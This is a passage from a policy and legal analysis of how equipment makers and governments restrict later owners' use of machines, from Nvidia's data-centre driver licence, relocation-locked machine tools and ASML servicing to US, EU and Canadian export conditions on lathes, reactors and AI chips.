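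Section 117(c) also protects only repair. In the 1980s Allen-Myland altered IBM's 3090 mainframes for their owners, sometimes dividing one machine into two smaller ones. Each new machine needed its own copy of IBM's microcode, the low-level code that controls the processor, and Allen-Myland made the copies. A federal court held in 1990 that this copying infringed IBM's copyright. Section 117(c), enacted later, would probably not have changed the result, since it defines repair as restoring a machine to its original specifications and any authorised changes to them. Despite its 1956 settlement, IBM could use copyright to control some of what independent firms built from its machines.

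Another 1998 law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, bans breaking technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, which expire after three years unless renewed. Repairers have won them for tractors and other vehicles, phones, home appliances, medical devices and consumer products. In 2024 campaigners asked for an exemption covering commercial and industrial equipment, including factory controllers and business servers, but obtained one only for equipment that prepares food in shops and restaurants, such as ice cream machines. The exemptions do not allow anyone to sell tools for breaking the locks.

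The Federal Circuit gave Custom Hardware some protection here as well, reasoning that the ban does not apply when breaking the lock does not lead to copyright infringement. The Ninth Circuit refused to follow that reading in *MDY*. A technician who bypasses the lock on an AI server is therefore at more risk in California than the *Storage Technology* case suggests.

### GeForce drivers in data centres

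Nvidia sells similar chips to gamers and data centres at very different prices. In 2017 its best GeForce gaming card launched at $699, while its leading data-centre card cost around $10,000. Some AI work ran well enough on the gaming card, and Nvidia had already sold the hardware, so after *Lexmark* it had no patent claim against a buyer who put such cards in a server room. It restricted this use through the driver licence instead. The version that became notorious late that year prohibited "datacenter deployment", except for blockchain processing.

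Nvidia's current text, dated 25 February 2025, has no exception for blockchains. Drivers for GeForce and Titan cards are licensed only for cards "you own" and are "not licensed for datacenter deployment". A separate clause bars using the software for commercial hosting services unless the agreement expressly allows it. The licence ends automatically, without notice, if the user breaks any term, and the user must then destroy every copy. Users also agree to provide information that Nvidia reasonably requests to check compliance, a mild form of audit right.

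The wording avoids most of the difficulty in *MDY* because Nvidia withholds permission to install the driver in data centres, rather than asking the user to promise to keep the cards out of them. Installing a program means copying it, so an operator that installs the driver in a data centre has arguably made an unlicensed copy from the start, and Nvidia can sue for infringement as well as breach.

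The licence also covers resale. It is not transferable, so a gamer who sells a card cannot pass on the right to use the driver, but the buyer can download the driver for free. Under the older text the "Customer" was whoever downloaded the software, and under the current one it is whoever uses it, so each new owner makes its own agreement with Nvidia. A buyer who gets the driver some other way and claims never to have accepted the terms has no obvious right to copy it. Linux versions are a partial exception, since Nvidia lets people redistribute them, but only if they pass on the agreement too.

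People can still miss the restriction. In the Launchpad bug report *Wrong license information for NVidia proprietary driver*, a user describes finding the clause while downloading a driver for a different machine, then remembering that they had a server with a GeForce card at the German hosting company Hetzner. The user complained that Ubuntu, the version of Linux on that server, supplied the driver with the wrong licence information. Customers who rent such servers have a further problem under the current terms, because they do not own the cards.

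Nvidia has never defined "datacenter" in either text. Rows of servers in a warehouse clearly count, but eight gaming cards in a university basement might not. When the clause was criticised in December 2017, the company said it did not intend to stop researchers from using the cards for non-commercial work below data-centre scale. The Japanese hosting company Sakura Internet reportedly withdrew servers with Titan cards around the same time. But online marketplaces such as Vast.ai and RunPod have openly rented out GeForce cards by the hour for years, including some in commercial data centres, so the clause has not ended the practice.

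Nvidia might not win much in damages from a lawsuit. In the United States a copyright owner can choose statutory damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes, however many copies the infringer made. If a court treated the driver as one work, an operator with 10,000 GeForce cards would face at most $15 a card. Nvidia could instead claim the profits from the infringement, or its own lost sales of data-centre cards, but it would have to prove them. An injunction would do the operator more harm, since the cards are of little use for AI without a driver. In 2022 Nvidia published the part of its Linux driver that runs inside the operating system's core as open source, but CUDA, the software that most AI programs rely on, still needs proprietary components from Nvidia.

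Offenders who advertise are easier to find than B's missile parts. Nvidia also discloses in its licence that it will collect information about Windows users' hardware at installation, but AI servers mostly run Linux.

The clause protects Nvidia's prices. The same licence mentions military use only as an example of a critical application for which Nvidia has not tested the software, and it makes the user responsible for any harm. Otherwise it relies on a general promise to obey export laws, including those on end users and end uses. A supplier that can write a location limit into a free driver licence could also write in a ban on particular kinds of AI work, and the ban would bind later owners in much the same way. But such a ban is closer to the rule against automated play in *MDY* than a location limit is. To rely on copyright, the supplier would have to write the ban as a limit on permission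 to copy, and a court might still treat it as a restriction on use.

Software licences can also apply to tenants, who buy no hardware. NVIDIA (2018) issued a licence for data-centre drivers that cloud companies include in the virtual machines (software-defined computers) they rent out. The licence is written as an agreement between Nvidia and the person using the driver, even though that person received it from the cloud company. In more recent terms for its business software, Nvidia treats clicking "Deploy", or going ahead after seeing the terms, as acceptance. A tenant that has never ordered anything from Nvidia can therefore have contractual obligations to it, which Nvidia could not create just by selling a server to the tenant's provider.

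## Dependence on the maker for parts, service and unlocking

Nvidia would have to sue an operator that ignored its driver licence. A maker can enforce a restriction without suing if it controls something the machine needs to keep working. Suppose B's lathe needs a new part every few months and only the maker sells it. B has promised the maker nothing, but the maker can refuse to sell B the part until B promises to do no weapons work. Privity matters much less when every later owner depends on the maker in this way.

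How soon a refusal affects the owner depends on what the maker withholds. A machine that needs a restart code stops at once. One that needs recalibrating gradually loses accuracy, and one that needs spare parts runs until something breaks. An owner may go years without needing a software update. The maker must also be free to refuse. If it gave a customer a five-year warranty with no exception for forbidden uses, withholding repairs from that customer would breach the warranty.

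### Machine tools that lock when moved

Some machine tools already have a lock meant to control resale. Around 2008 Mazak, the American arm of a Japanese builder, announced that it was fitting relocation detectors to all its new machines. Moving a machine trips the detector, and the machine will not restart until the owner gets a new code from Mazak, according to American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance*. Mazak wanted to stop owners from reselling to countries and companies that US and Japanese export law barred from buying. American Machinist's *Machine Tools as WMDs* describes a builder that had been putting detectors in machines bound for Asia since 2001 and in all its new machines since April 2007.

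Builders had reason to worry about export violations. In June 2007 Mitutoyo, which makes precision measuring devices, was fined about $350,000 for breaking export controls and banned from exporting certain products for three years, and four former executives received prison sentences. American Machinist's *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance* gives the example of a dealer, with a client in Iran, who offers an honest factory owner in Eastern Europe a 25% premium for a new machine, "no questions asked". An end-use clause does little to prevent that sale, but a detector stops the machine from starting once the client has it.

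The detector works even if B has never heard of it, and the maker learns of the move when B calls for a code. But it reacts only to movement, so it does nothing if A starts machining missile parts without moving the lathe, or if B buys A's whole company, workshop included. The lock therefore enforces a limit on location, and the maker still has to decide whether to believe what B says about the new site and the work planned there. Readers commenting on Techdirt's *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products* described a version that also checks the machine's position by satellite, so that a code works only at the declared address. One of them noted that satellite signals often don't reach inside buildings.

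The lock also inconveniences honest owners, because moving a machine across the same workshop can trip it and leave them waiting for the maker. In a forum discussion on Boing Boing's *North Korea owes its nukes to the amazing, flexible CNC mill*, a commenter relayed a complaint from a company with eight machining centres, whose supplier had said that unlocking them would take a month. This is weak evidence that the problem is common, but Mazak's American president admitted when he announced the detectors that they might put some buyers off. The same commenter noted that an owner can replace the locked controller with another one and accept somewhat worse performance. That expense might deter a dealer who hoped for a quick profit, but it would hardly deter a government that wanted the machine for a weapons programme.

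### ASML's machines and the engineers who keep them running

Few machines depend on their maker as much as ASML's do. In 2025 ASML earned €8.2 billion of its €32.7 billion in sales from servicing and upgrading machines customers already had. It keeps full-time staff at customers' factories to calibrate machines, swap parts and do preventive maintenance, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains.

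ASML can reportedly also shut down its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines remotely. A Bloomberg story carried by the Taipei Times (2024), citing unnamed sources, said that ASML reassured Dutch officials in 2024 that it could do so if China invaded Taiwan. ASML declined to comment. The sources also said that EUV machines need such frequent upkeep that they soon stop working without ASML's spare parts. If so, the remote shut-off would matter mostly in the first days or weeks of an occupation. ASML has never publicly used it. TSMC, the biggest customer for these machines, does some routine maintenance itself. Its chairman hinted in 2023 that its factories would not work if an invader seized them.

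ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, but Chinese factories own many of its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which can still make fairly advanced chips if the factory exposes each layer several times. Governments, rather than ASML, determine what service these machines get. Since October 2022, US rules have stopped American toolmakers from servicing equipment in China's most advanced chip factories, while Dutch and Japanese companies have been able to continue. In September 2024, the Dutch government confirmed that ASML needs a licence to supply spare parts and software updates for restricted machines it has already sold, according to a Reuters report in AJOT. At the end of August, *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in* (van Gerven, 2024) had cited a Bloomberg report that some of these licences would lapse at the end of the year. The ministry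 indicated that it planned no further limits on servicing.

ASML is allowed to keep the machines running, but it cannot raise their throughput, or the accuracy with which they line up each layer on the one below, by more than 1%, according to Fudzilla, a technology news site. Chinese factories upgrade them in other ways, buying better components on the second-hand market, some of them from dismantled machines abroad, and hiring independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, to fit them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation, adds that it is hard to tell a like-for-like replacement from an upgrade when outsiders do the work. TrendForce (2025) passed on a report that Chinese engineers had damaged a DUV machine while trying to copy it and had to ask ASML for help.

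The *MATCH Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), a bill before the US Congress, would go much further. It tells US officials to press allied governments to require licences for any servicing at listed Chinese factories and to refuse them. Allies would have 150 days to comply. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' equipment, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. The US would base its claim to jurisdiction on the American technology in the machines.

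Estimates of the effect vary widely. ChinaTalk mentions experts who think the affected tools would be inoperable within a year, but doubts that the factories would stop so abruptly. ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, mostly hire Chinese engineers for work in China, who could go on repairing the same machines for the factories at higher pay. Parts are the bigger problem. A DUV machine's laser wears out, for example, and the usual suppliers are an ASML subsidiary and a Japanese company, though a Beijing company might be able to provide a substitute. ChinaTalk still thinks losing ASML's machines altogether could stall advanced Chinese chipmaking for some years.

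In October 2022, within days of the new US rules, American suppliers withdrew their engineers from YMTC, a Chinese maker of memory chips. YMTC kept producing and was selling a newer generation of chips by early 2025, which counts against any forecast that assumes a factory cannot replace foreign engineers. But YMTC could still use Dutch and Japanese suppliers, so its experience is weak evidence of what would happen if all foreign suppliers withdrew at once.

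Congress had not passed the bill as of early December 2026. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported in July that it would go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, and lawmakers were still trying to attach it in late November. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) quotes the Dutch trade minister's reply that his country "will not be dictated to". On 5 December, The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that the prime minister would appeal to Congress directly. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China, and its finance chief says that restrictions only speed up Chinese rivals. Reuters reported in July, in a story carried by Euronext, that China had started producing its own immersion DUV machines, the more advanced type of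 DUV.

### Trains that would not start

A maker can also hide a lock in its equipment. In 2022, four Impuls trains belonging to the regional operator in Lower Silesia, Poland, would not start. Railway Technology reports that the operator had chosen SPS, an independent workshop, to service them instead of Newag, their manufacturer. SPS ran into software problems it could not explain and hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish hackers.

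The hacker group Dragon Sector says it found code that, in two instances, made a train fail if it was at a competitor's workshop (described by Gizmodo). According to Rollingstock World, the hackers also found a lock that engaged after a million kilometres. Newag, the manufacturer, has denied wrongdoing. The locks took effect as soon as their conditions were met, and the operator was so short of trains that it gave the hackers only a week to get them running. After that, it planned to send the trains back to Newag, which had assured it that it could fix the problem, for more expensive servicing. The hackers got the trains running.

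Newag then sued SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw for almost 6 million złoty (about €1.4 million), partly for copyright infringement. According to Woźniak in *Newag admits*, Newag conceded when the case opened in August 2024 that the hackers had not modified the trains' software. Poland's competition authority and prosecutors have also taken up the matter.

A hidden lock cannot enforce a use restriction, because an owner can only obey a restriction it knows about. The Lower Silesian operator saw only that trains had broken down in someone else's workshop, so the workshop seemed to be at fault. A lathe maker that wanted to prevent weapons work would have to announce its lock, as Mazak did.

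### Tractors and the dealer's software

Deere, the American maker of John Deere tractors, controlled repairs through its Service ADVISOR program. Computers control many of a tractor's functions, and some repairs aren't finished until the program has reprogrammed those computers or registered a new part. Deere gave the full program only to its authorised dealers. The version it offered to farmers and independent repairers could not reprogram the computers and lacked full diagnostics and access to Deere's troubleshooting database, according to a summary of the case by the law firm Paul, Weiss. A farmer who owned a combine outright and had the replacement part could still have to wait for a dealer during harvest. Some farmers used unofficial software for their own repairs, according to a press report collected in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026).

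Remote locks on Deere machines have also worked against thieves. In spring 2022 Russian troops took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol in southern Ukraine, CNN reported. Some of the machines travelled more than 1,000 km to Chechnya, where the thieves could not start the combine harvesters because someone had locked them remotely. CNN's Ukrainian source said the thieves were looking for people in Russia who could bypass the lock, and could make some money by selling the machines for parts.

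In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, and a group of states sued Deere for monopolising repairs. A judge refused to dismiss the case that June, and the parties settled on 8 July 2026. Under the settlement, Deere would have to offer farmers and independent repairers the repair resources its dealers get, on fair and reasonable terms, for ten years. It would also have to share any new tool once more than half of its US dealers have it. According to the FTC, the functions covered include reprogramming electronic parts and restarting a machine after an emissions-related shutdown. The order takes effect only when the judge signs it, and the FTC's case page still listed the case as pending after the settlement was announced.

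Farmers had brought their own class action, and in May 2026 the same judge gave preliminary approval to a $99 million settlement. Anyone who has paid Deere's dealers to repair large farm equipment since January 2018 can claim until 31 December 2026, according to *John Deere $99M Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Levine, 2026). Access does not immediately end dependence, though. A self-repair service that Deere already offered had only about a thousand users a day a year after its launch, according to one of the articles that Tsai quotes.

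### Independent repairers and repair laws

Independent repairers need enough machines in use to make a living. There are many Deere tractors, and even the small Polish market had a workshop willing to challenge the train maker Newag. By 2024 ASML had shipped only a little over 200 EUV machines, most of them to a handful of customers, which leaves almost no room for independent repairers. Operators who cannot get new parts also take them from other machines, as Russian airlines have done with their leased jets. This shrinks the fleet but keeps the remaining machines working.

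In the United States, repair laws protect consumers and farmers better than factories. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), California, Colorado, Minnesota, New York, Oregon and Washington had laws in force at the start of 2026 that require makers of consumer electronics and other covered products to supply what repairers need. Texas joined them in September. Colorado has also had a law for farm equipment since 2024. New York's law leaves out equipment sold under business contracts, so a data centre there cannot use it to demand parts for its servers.

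The EU's repair directive, which has applied since 31 July 2026, requires manufacturers to repair certain products, including servers, after the legal guarantee runs out. Manufacturers owe this duty to consumers, very few of whom own servers. A 2019 EU regulation on the ecodesign of ordinary data-centre servers matters more to compute providers. It requires manufacturers to keep security updates for firmware (the built-in software that makes hardware work) available free of charge for at least eight years after they sell the last unit of a model. Other firmware updates must be free or fairly priced. Owners must also be able to remove components such as memory and graphics cards for repair or reuse. The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, lets business users of connected machines share the machines' data with a repairer of their choice.

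These laws conflict with any use restriction that relies on withholding service. If a lathe maker were bound by the terms of Deere's settlement, it would have to give B the same repair tools it gives its own dealers, whatever B made on the lathe. A lawmaker could write an exception for weapons work, but the maker would then decide who falls under the exception and would have a commercial reason to interpret it broadly. Public export law is a safer basis for refusal, since no repair law obliges a maker to supply someone when sanctions forbid it.

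### What an AI server needs from its supplier

An AI server with Nvidia GPUs runs several layers of Nvidia's software. Firmware starts up the GPUs and the links between them, and Nvidia signs it cryptographically so that the chip rejects altered versions. The driver and the CUDA software run on top of the firmware. Installed copies keep working if Nvidia stops sending new ones, and the ordinary data-centre driver runs without contacting Nvidia. Some optional software depends on a current licence, such as the software that divides a GPU among several virtual machines, which slows down if it cannot find a licence.

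Nvidia said in August 2025 that its GPUs had no kill switches and should not have them. If its GPUs have none, Nvidia has no equivalent of Mazak's code or ASML's remote shut-off, and refusing support would hurt an operator only gradually, as parts failed and software became outdated.

Operators can buy power supplies, pumps, drives and network cables from several suppliers, though the newest racks use more specialised versions. GPUs are harder to replace. The memory of a data-centre GPU sits in the same package as the processor, so a technician normally swaps the whole module. During the warranty, the server maker usually arranges the swap, and the replacement comes from Nvidia.

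*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) contains the best-known published failure data. It reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or about one every three hours. GPU problems caused 58.7% of them, or about 246. If each of those had destroyed a GPU, Meta would have lost roughly 1.5% of the cluster's GPUs in 54 days, or about 10% a year. The true rate of permanent loss was probably lower, because a restart fixes many GPU errors. Meta kept the cluster training more than 90% of the time, and its staff had to intervene on a large scale only three times, so they already had most of the skill needed to handle failures.

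*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui et al., 2025) examined two and a half years of records from Delta, an American academic supercomputer with 1,056 Nvidia GPUs. Memory errors were about three times as frequent per GPU on the H100s as on the older A100s, although other critical parts of the H100 were more reliable. The study projected that larger systems would need about 5% spare capacity to keep running through GPU failures.

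Most H100 servers hold eight GPUs, and a large training job uses all eight. A rough calculation shows why salvaging parts matters so much. It assumes that GPUs fail independently at a constant rate, that no replacements arrive and that nothing else breaks.

| Years without supplier | GPUs working, 5% lost a year | Servers with all eight working, no swapping | GPUs working, 10% lost a year | Servers with all eight working, no swapping |
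|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 66% | 90% | 43% |
| 2 | 90% | 44% | 81% | 19% |
| 3 | 86% | 29% | 73% | 8% |

At the higher rate, an operator that cannot move GPUs between servers loses most of its complete servers within about a year. An operator that can use GPUs from broken servers to repair others still has close to three-quarters of its servers complete after three years. Swapping modules requires trained technicians and test equipment, but not Nvidia's permission.

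Owners can also get support from independent repairers instead of the maker. In July 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen repaired Nvidia AI chips, many of which US export rules had barred from sale in China. These included the H100, which had never been legal to export there. One company handled up to 500 chips a month. Nvidia objected that only it and its approved partners could provide the service that customers need.

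How long a cluster could run without its supplier depends on how it is used. A company that trains its own models on its own H100s could probably carry on for two or three years with spares, salvaged modules and a frozen set of software. A compute provider that rents GPUs to outside customers has less time. Researchers keep finding security flaws in GPU drivers and related software, including some that could let one tenant break into the machine it shares with others. Nvidia publishes fixes several times a year. A provider that could not install them would expose its tenants to known attacks, and careful customers might leave within months, well before many of its GPUs had failed.

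The newest equipment probably increases dependence on the maker. Nvidia's rack-scale systems join 72 GPUs into one liquid-cooled unit through proprietary switches, and a repairer who can fix a single H100 may not know how to bring such a rack back into service. There are also fewer retired racks than old H100 servers to strip for parts. If suppliers move more of their sales to such systems, withdrawing support will hurt owners sooner than it does now.

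## End-use conditions imposed by governments

Export law can bind someone who buys a lathe second-hand or services it, even if they never agreed to any restrictions. A government enforcing that law does not have to prove that it lost money, as the maker usually would, but it still has to find out about the breach and get hold of the person responsible.

### Rules that stay with the item

An American-made machine stays subject to the US Export Administration Regulations wherever it goes and whoever owns it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these rules, which also cover foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts, usually 25%, and some foreign goods made with American technology or equipment. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan with American tools and software, so BIS claims authority over the chips whether they are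 in Malaysia or Texas.

An export takes an item out of the United States, and a re-export takes it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country, so it can happen without the machine moving. Suppose the lathe is American and is in a country where BIS restricts missile work. If A sells it to B in the same country, knowing that B will use it to make missile parts, A needs a licence. If B bought it to make pump shafts and later accepts a missile order, B may need one too. Another provision forbids anyone to finance, store, transport or service an item knowing that someone has broken the rules with it or is about to. This provision covers C and could cover B's bank.

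Liability under the end-use rules depends largely on knowledge. BIS treats awareness that a fact is highly probable as knowledge and can infer that awareness from deliberate avoidance of the facts, so a dealer cannot protect itself by asking no questions. A second owner who had no reason for suspicion will often not be liable under these rules, much as a buyer without notice is not bound by a servitude. For many other violations, BIS can impose civil penalties without proving knowledge.

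A civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction. Wilful offenders risk up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million for each violation. BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from dealing in items subject to the regulations. A factory or compute provider that depends on American equipment may fear a denial order more than a fine. These penalties are a much weaker threat to a buyer with no American suppliers, bank accounts or travel plans.

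### Promises to governments

Most other governments control goods mainly when they leave the country, then rely on the buyer's promise. An end-user undertaking is a signed statement, required by a government, of who will use an exported item and for what. It typically names the site, and the buyer often promises not to re-export the item without permission. The wording can be almost identical to a private end-use clause, but a false statement may be a crime, and the government can refuse the buyer's next licence.

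Arms suppliers often require retransfer consent, so the buyer must get the supplier's permission before passing the equipment on. In January 2023 Poland sought Germany's permission to give Ukraine its German-made Leopard 2 tanks. In 2022 Switzerland refused to let Germany send Ukraine Swiss-made ammunition for anti-aircraft guns. Germany complied, but the German manufacturer Rheinmetall then set up a production line for that ammunition. Governments usually honour these conditions because they will want to buy again, but a supplier that refuses too often gives them a reason to buy elsewhere.

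Some governments send inspectors to check how exported goods are used. BIS officers carried out just over a thousand end-use checks a year in the early 2020s, covering every kind of controlled good. An officer needs the host government's cooperation to enter a foreign factory, and China long delayed such visits. In October 2022 BIS announced that it would put a company on a list that makes trade harder if the host government blocked a check for 60 days, and that after another 60 days it could move the company to the much stricter Entity List. Checks in China increased after that.

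An export licence can have some effect even after the buyer breaks it. In 1994 the US government licensed McDonnell Douglas, an aircraft maker, to sell 19 second-hand machine tools from a plant in Ohio to a Chinese state company, which was to use them to build civil airliners at a machining centre in Beijing. Six of the tools went instead to a factory in Nanchang that made military aircraft and cruise missiles, and the Beijing centre did not exist. McDonnell Douglas reported the diversion in 1995. American officials refused to approve the Nanchang site, and the Chinese company moved the tools to Shanghai, whereas Siemens never got its turbines moved out of Crimea. McDonnell Douglas later paid a civil penalty of about $2.1 million.

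### The CIRUS reactor

Canada had less success with CIRUS, a 40-megawatt research reactor that it supplied to India as aid. In the 1956 agreement, India promised to use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes. The United States supplied heavy water, which the reactor needed to run, in return for a similar promise. The Canadian agreement did not provide for international inspections.

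By 1971 Canada suspected that India was planning a nuclear explosion. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau wrote to Indira Gandhi, his Indian counterpart, that Canada would not consider such an explosion peaceful. She replied that there was no need to interpret the agreement for a hypothetical case. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from CIRUS and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The phrase had some basis at the time, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested nuclear explosives for digging and mining.

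Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days of India's 1974 nuclear test and ended it in 1976. By then India could make fuel for the CIRUS reactor itself, and it ran the reactor until 2010. Canada had a promise of peaceful use from the Indian government, the reactor had never been resold, and Canada knew where it was. But the promise didn't define "peaceful", and India no longer needed Canada's help. Supplier countries responded to the test by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines rule out nuclear explosives of any kind and require inspections.

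### The EU's "no re-export to Russia" clause

Since 20 March 2024, the EU has required exporters of certain goods to include a contract clause that prohibits re-export to Russia or for use in Russia. The requirement is in Article 12g of Regulation 833/2014, which the EU added in December 2023. The goods include aircraft parts, firearms and "common high-priority" goods that Russian arms makers need, such as electronic components and computer-controlled lathes. Exporters can omit the clause when they sell to close partners such as the United States and Japan.

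The contract must also provide adequate remedies for a breach. Under the European Commission's guidance, the remedies should be strong enough to deter breaches. The Commission's model clause includes termination and a penalty set as a percentage of the price. An exporter that learns of a breach must tell its national authority.

The duty corrects a weakness of the lathe maker's clause by requiring sellers to include the restriction even when they gain nothing from it, along with a penalty that does not depend on proof of loss. Privity still prevents the exporter from suing later buyers under the contract. The model clause also requires the buyer only to use its "best efforts" to stop later resellers from defeating the ban, not to guarantee that they will comply. If A in Kazakhstan sells the lathe to B, who sends it to Russia, the exporter can sue A at most.

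There is little evidence on the clause's effect, partly because it was introduced alongside many other sanctions and trade figures cannot separate their effects. The controls as a whole have made goods more expensive for Russia without cutting off its supply. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that prices of export-controlled goods shipped from China to Russia rose by about 87% between 2021 and 2024, against 9% for similar goods sent elsewhere.

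The EU has supplemented the clause with other measures. In June 2024 it required exporters of high-priority goods to assess the risk of diversion. In February 2026 the Commission proposed banning exports of computer-controlled machine tools to countries where the risk of re-export to Russia was high. Such a ban does not depend on a promise from A, but it also stops honest workshops in those countries from buying the tools from EU exporters.

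### Selling H200s to China

US conditions on AI chips now extend to tenants. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse a licence to sell China chips like Nvidia's H200, a data-centre GPU from 2024. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a total processing performance (TPP, the measure of a chip's computing power in US export rules) below 21,000. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify.

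Some of the conditions protect American customers. The exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. For any given chip, the total computing power shipped to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what US customers have received for domestic use. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, cites reports that by January Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s, when Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. To fill those orders under the cap, Nvidia would need to have shipped four million H200s to US customers.

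The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons purposes, and that no military user will get remote access to them. If the Chinese buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended tenants from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries. It must also collect the buyer's procedures for screening customers and describe the site's physical security.

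One condition goes further than anything in the lathe example, because it restricts who may receive what the equipment produces. Neither a buyer that rents out the chips nor its tenants may pass on model weights trained on those chips to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model.

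The strongest check covers only the least important matter, whether the chips perform as described. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment for this before it leaves the United States. Information on tenants comes from the Chinese buyer through the exporter, which wants the sale. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but does not explain how it would do so inside a Chinese data centre. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the policy as replacing strict exclusion with managed access, and notes that it raises immediate questions about whether anyone could enforce it.

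The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier tried vetting data centres instead of individual sales. Under its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), a data centre in certain countries could get approval in advance and then receive chips more quickly. The risk of losing that approval gives an operator a reason to follow the conditions.

### Renting chips outside China

A Chinese company that wanted chips for its own data centre in Malaysia still faced a presumption of refusal after January, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian provider. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS confirmed that position in 2014.

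The rule that narrowed the gap took effect on 19 November 2026. Its aim is to stop companies from using rented computing in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the new section 744.24, which requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer a chip if the person doing so knows that a data centre will use it to supply a "significant" volume of computing power to certain foreign-based companies. The Bureau applies this test to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The licence requirement applies to the chip itself, and the Bureau did not declare that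 renting one out is an export.

The volume counts as significant above 12,000,000 TPP. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that an operator must add up the computing power across "linked data centres", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider therefore cannot avoid the limit by spreading one Chinese customer's computing across three linked sites. The usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply, so building the chips into a foreign server does not exempt them.

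The rule also covers changes of use after the sale. Suppose a provider in Japan buys chips for local customers and two years later rents a large block of them to a Chinese AI company. Whoever makes that change, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, needs a licence at that point. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the person who holds the chips was not a party to the original transaction. A lender that seized the servers and began renting them out would be bound by the same rule. No private method gives a chip supplier such direct control over a later owner.

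BIS had more trouble with services that were already running. A provider that supplied Chinese customers above the threshold before the rule came out must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". That wording suggests a weak point, since it is hard to identify a new export or transfer that needs a licence if the chips arrived lawfully and their use has not changed. BIS may have to rely on refusing future chips, which is closer to a supplier withdrawing service than to a prosecution. The rule also makes claims about the legal status of earlier deployments that Morrison Foerster calls "contestable", and a court might have to settle them.

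An exception covers commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that social media companies and online shops show their users. These systems run on the same kinds of chips as language models, so a provider that relies on the exception must either find out what its tenant is computing or trust what the tenant says.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's tenants are, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion, which gives their governments a reason to watch local data centres.

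### How many chips the threshold allows

TPP is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. About 571 chips at January's TPP ceiling of 21,000 would together reach the threshold of 12,000,000. Nvidia's published speed for the H200 is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 15,832, so it takes about 758 H200s, or 95 servers of eight, to reach the threshold. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them are enough, and five racks of 72 would exceed the threshold.

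This threshold is small by the standards of AI training. Meta's cluster of about 16,000 H100s, which have the same TPP as H200s, was about 21 times the threshold. A Chinese company that stayed just under the limit would need more than three years to do the work that Meta's cluster did in 54 days, even if nothing went wrong.

However, a company could rent 300 B200s from each of ten unrelated providers. Training one large model across ten sites is difficult, but running a trained model for customers is easy to divide, because each site can hold a copy and answer some of the requests. The limit will probably hinder Chinese companies' training abroad much more than their use of trained models.

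The rule also does not cover chips that stay in the United States. *No Red Flags*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026).

### Smuggling and inspections

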